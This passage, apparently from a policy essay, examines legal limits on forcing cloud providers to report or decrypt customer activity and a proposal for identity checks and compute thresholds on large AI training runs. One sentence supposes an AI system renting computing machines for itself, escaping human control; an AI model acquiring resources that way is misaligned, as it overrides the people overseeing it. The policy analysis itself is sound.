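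The answer may depend on how clear the terms are and whether the customer understood them. Customers can miss even a clear rule. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft bans cryptocurrency mining on Azure without pre-approval* (2022) reports that Microsoft's mining ban took effect unnoticed until a post in an Azure forum pointed it out.

### Making a provider report or decrypt

A provider might also object on its own behalf under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak and can also limit its power to make companies disclose information. Courts are fairly lenient about required disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. Lu expects them to allow a rule requiring providers to report a customer's identity, or that a training run took place and how much computing it used.

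A duty to judge whether a model could help hackers would be more vulnerable, because it requires an opinion about something the provider may be unable to examine. A classifier's result lies between fact and opinion. Whether a customer trained a model is a question of fact, but a provider that relies on telemetry can give only a probable answer. A report that gave the measurements and the classifier's error rate would probably be easier to defend than one that said only that the customer was training.

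Lu's strongest objection is to any rule that would force providers to break their own encryption. AWS, Google and Microsoft all offer confidential computing, and Microsoft has stated that it does not build back doors into its products. Lu argues that making a company write decryption software would be compelled speech, since the code would contradict the company's public promises. A similar dispute arose in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to bypass an iPhone's security. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the court never fully resolved the question.

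This argument is less certain than the one about usage records. Some legal scholars believe that purely functional code doesn't count as speech for this purpose. But a provider that classifies training by power draw or network traffic doesn't have to decrypt anything, so the dispute matters mainly if telemetry is inadequate.

Lu recommends limiting reports to objective usage data but acknowledges that the information easiest to collect without invading privacy may not be the best indicator of danger. A regulator could learn that a customer used a great deal of computing but not whether the resulting model was harmful.

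### The case for making providers check

Egan and Heim think usage data would be enough for a useful system. In 2023, they proposed that the US require cloud providers to verify the identity of customers who use very large amounts of computing, as banks do with their clients. Providers would keep records, look for signs of fraud and report customers who matched high-risk profiles set by the government.

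US export controls restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim oppose a complete ban on such rentals because it could cost US providers business and encourage China to develop alternatives. They prefer supervised access, since a provider can see how much computing power a customer is using and end the rental at any time, while the US cannot take back a chip once it is sold.

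They also want the government to learn of major advances earlier and to know which companies it needs to talk to. Their proposal would also guard against an AI system that tried to rent machines for itself, because a provider would have to confirm that a legitimate legal entity was behind the account.

The scheme would use a threshold for total computation, which providers can estimate from the chip-hours on customers' bills. A provider can rule out anyone who rented too few chip-hours to reach the threshold, although the bill does not show how efficiently the customer used the chips. Even at their theoretical peak, H100s would need about 2.8 million chip-hours to reach the EU's threshold.

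Egan and Heim argue that this requires no sacrifice of privacy, because providers already have the figures. That is true of the calculation, but less so of the system as a whole, because telling the government who a customer is and how much computing they use gives it information it did not have.

Their proposal also depends less on the mining precedent than it may appear to. A provider can apply a threshold for total computation without knowing whether the customer is training a model or running a chatbot. Many large inference customers would cross it too, but flagging them does little harm if the only consequence is an identity check. A provider that must report every training run, however, needs either an honest declaration from the customer or a classifier, which would again raise false alarms.

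Besides the trade groups' doubts in 2024 about what providers can detect, there are practical objections. Lu explains how malicious customers could use stolen documents, hide behind shell companies or buy access to accounts that a provider had already verified. In this explanation, Lu cites 2021 letters on the earlier order about identity checks from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group.

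Miners have used similar methods, so this concern is realistic. False identities would be less useful to a developer who needs tens of thousands of connected chips, because a provider is likely to negotiate such a large contract directly and can afford to investigate the company behind it. Splitting the work among several providers is a more serious problem, because each would see only part of it. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to cooperate, and ask the government to explain how providers can share information without breaking antitrust law.

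They also acknowledge that customers could go abroad. In the short term, the US has influence through its large share of the cloud market and its position in the chip supply chain, but they expect the scheme to need international support in the long term. A provider loses little if a miner it turns away goes elsewhere, but a government that drives a secretive developer to a foreign provider may lose its only source of information about the training run.

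Under Egan and Heim's proposal, the government could also require providers to refuse service to certain customers. A provider would cut off a developer much as it now cuts off a miner, but the government would decide who was too dangerous to serve. The provider would still have to handle the customer's complaint if the flag was wrong.
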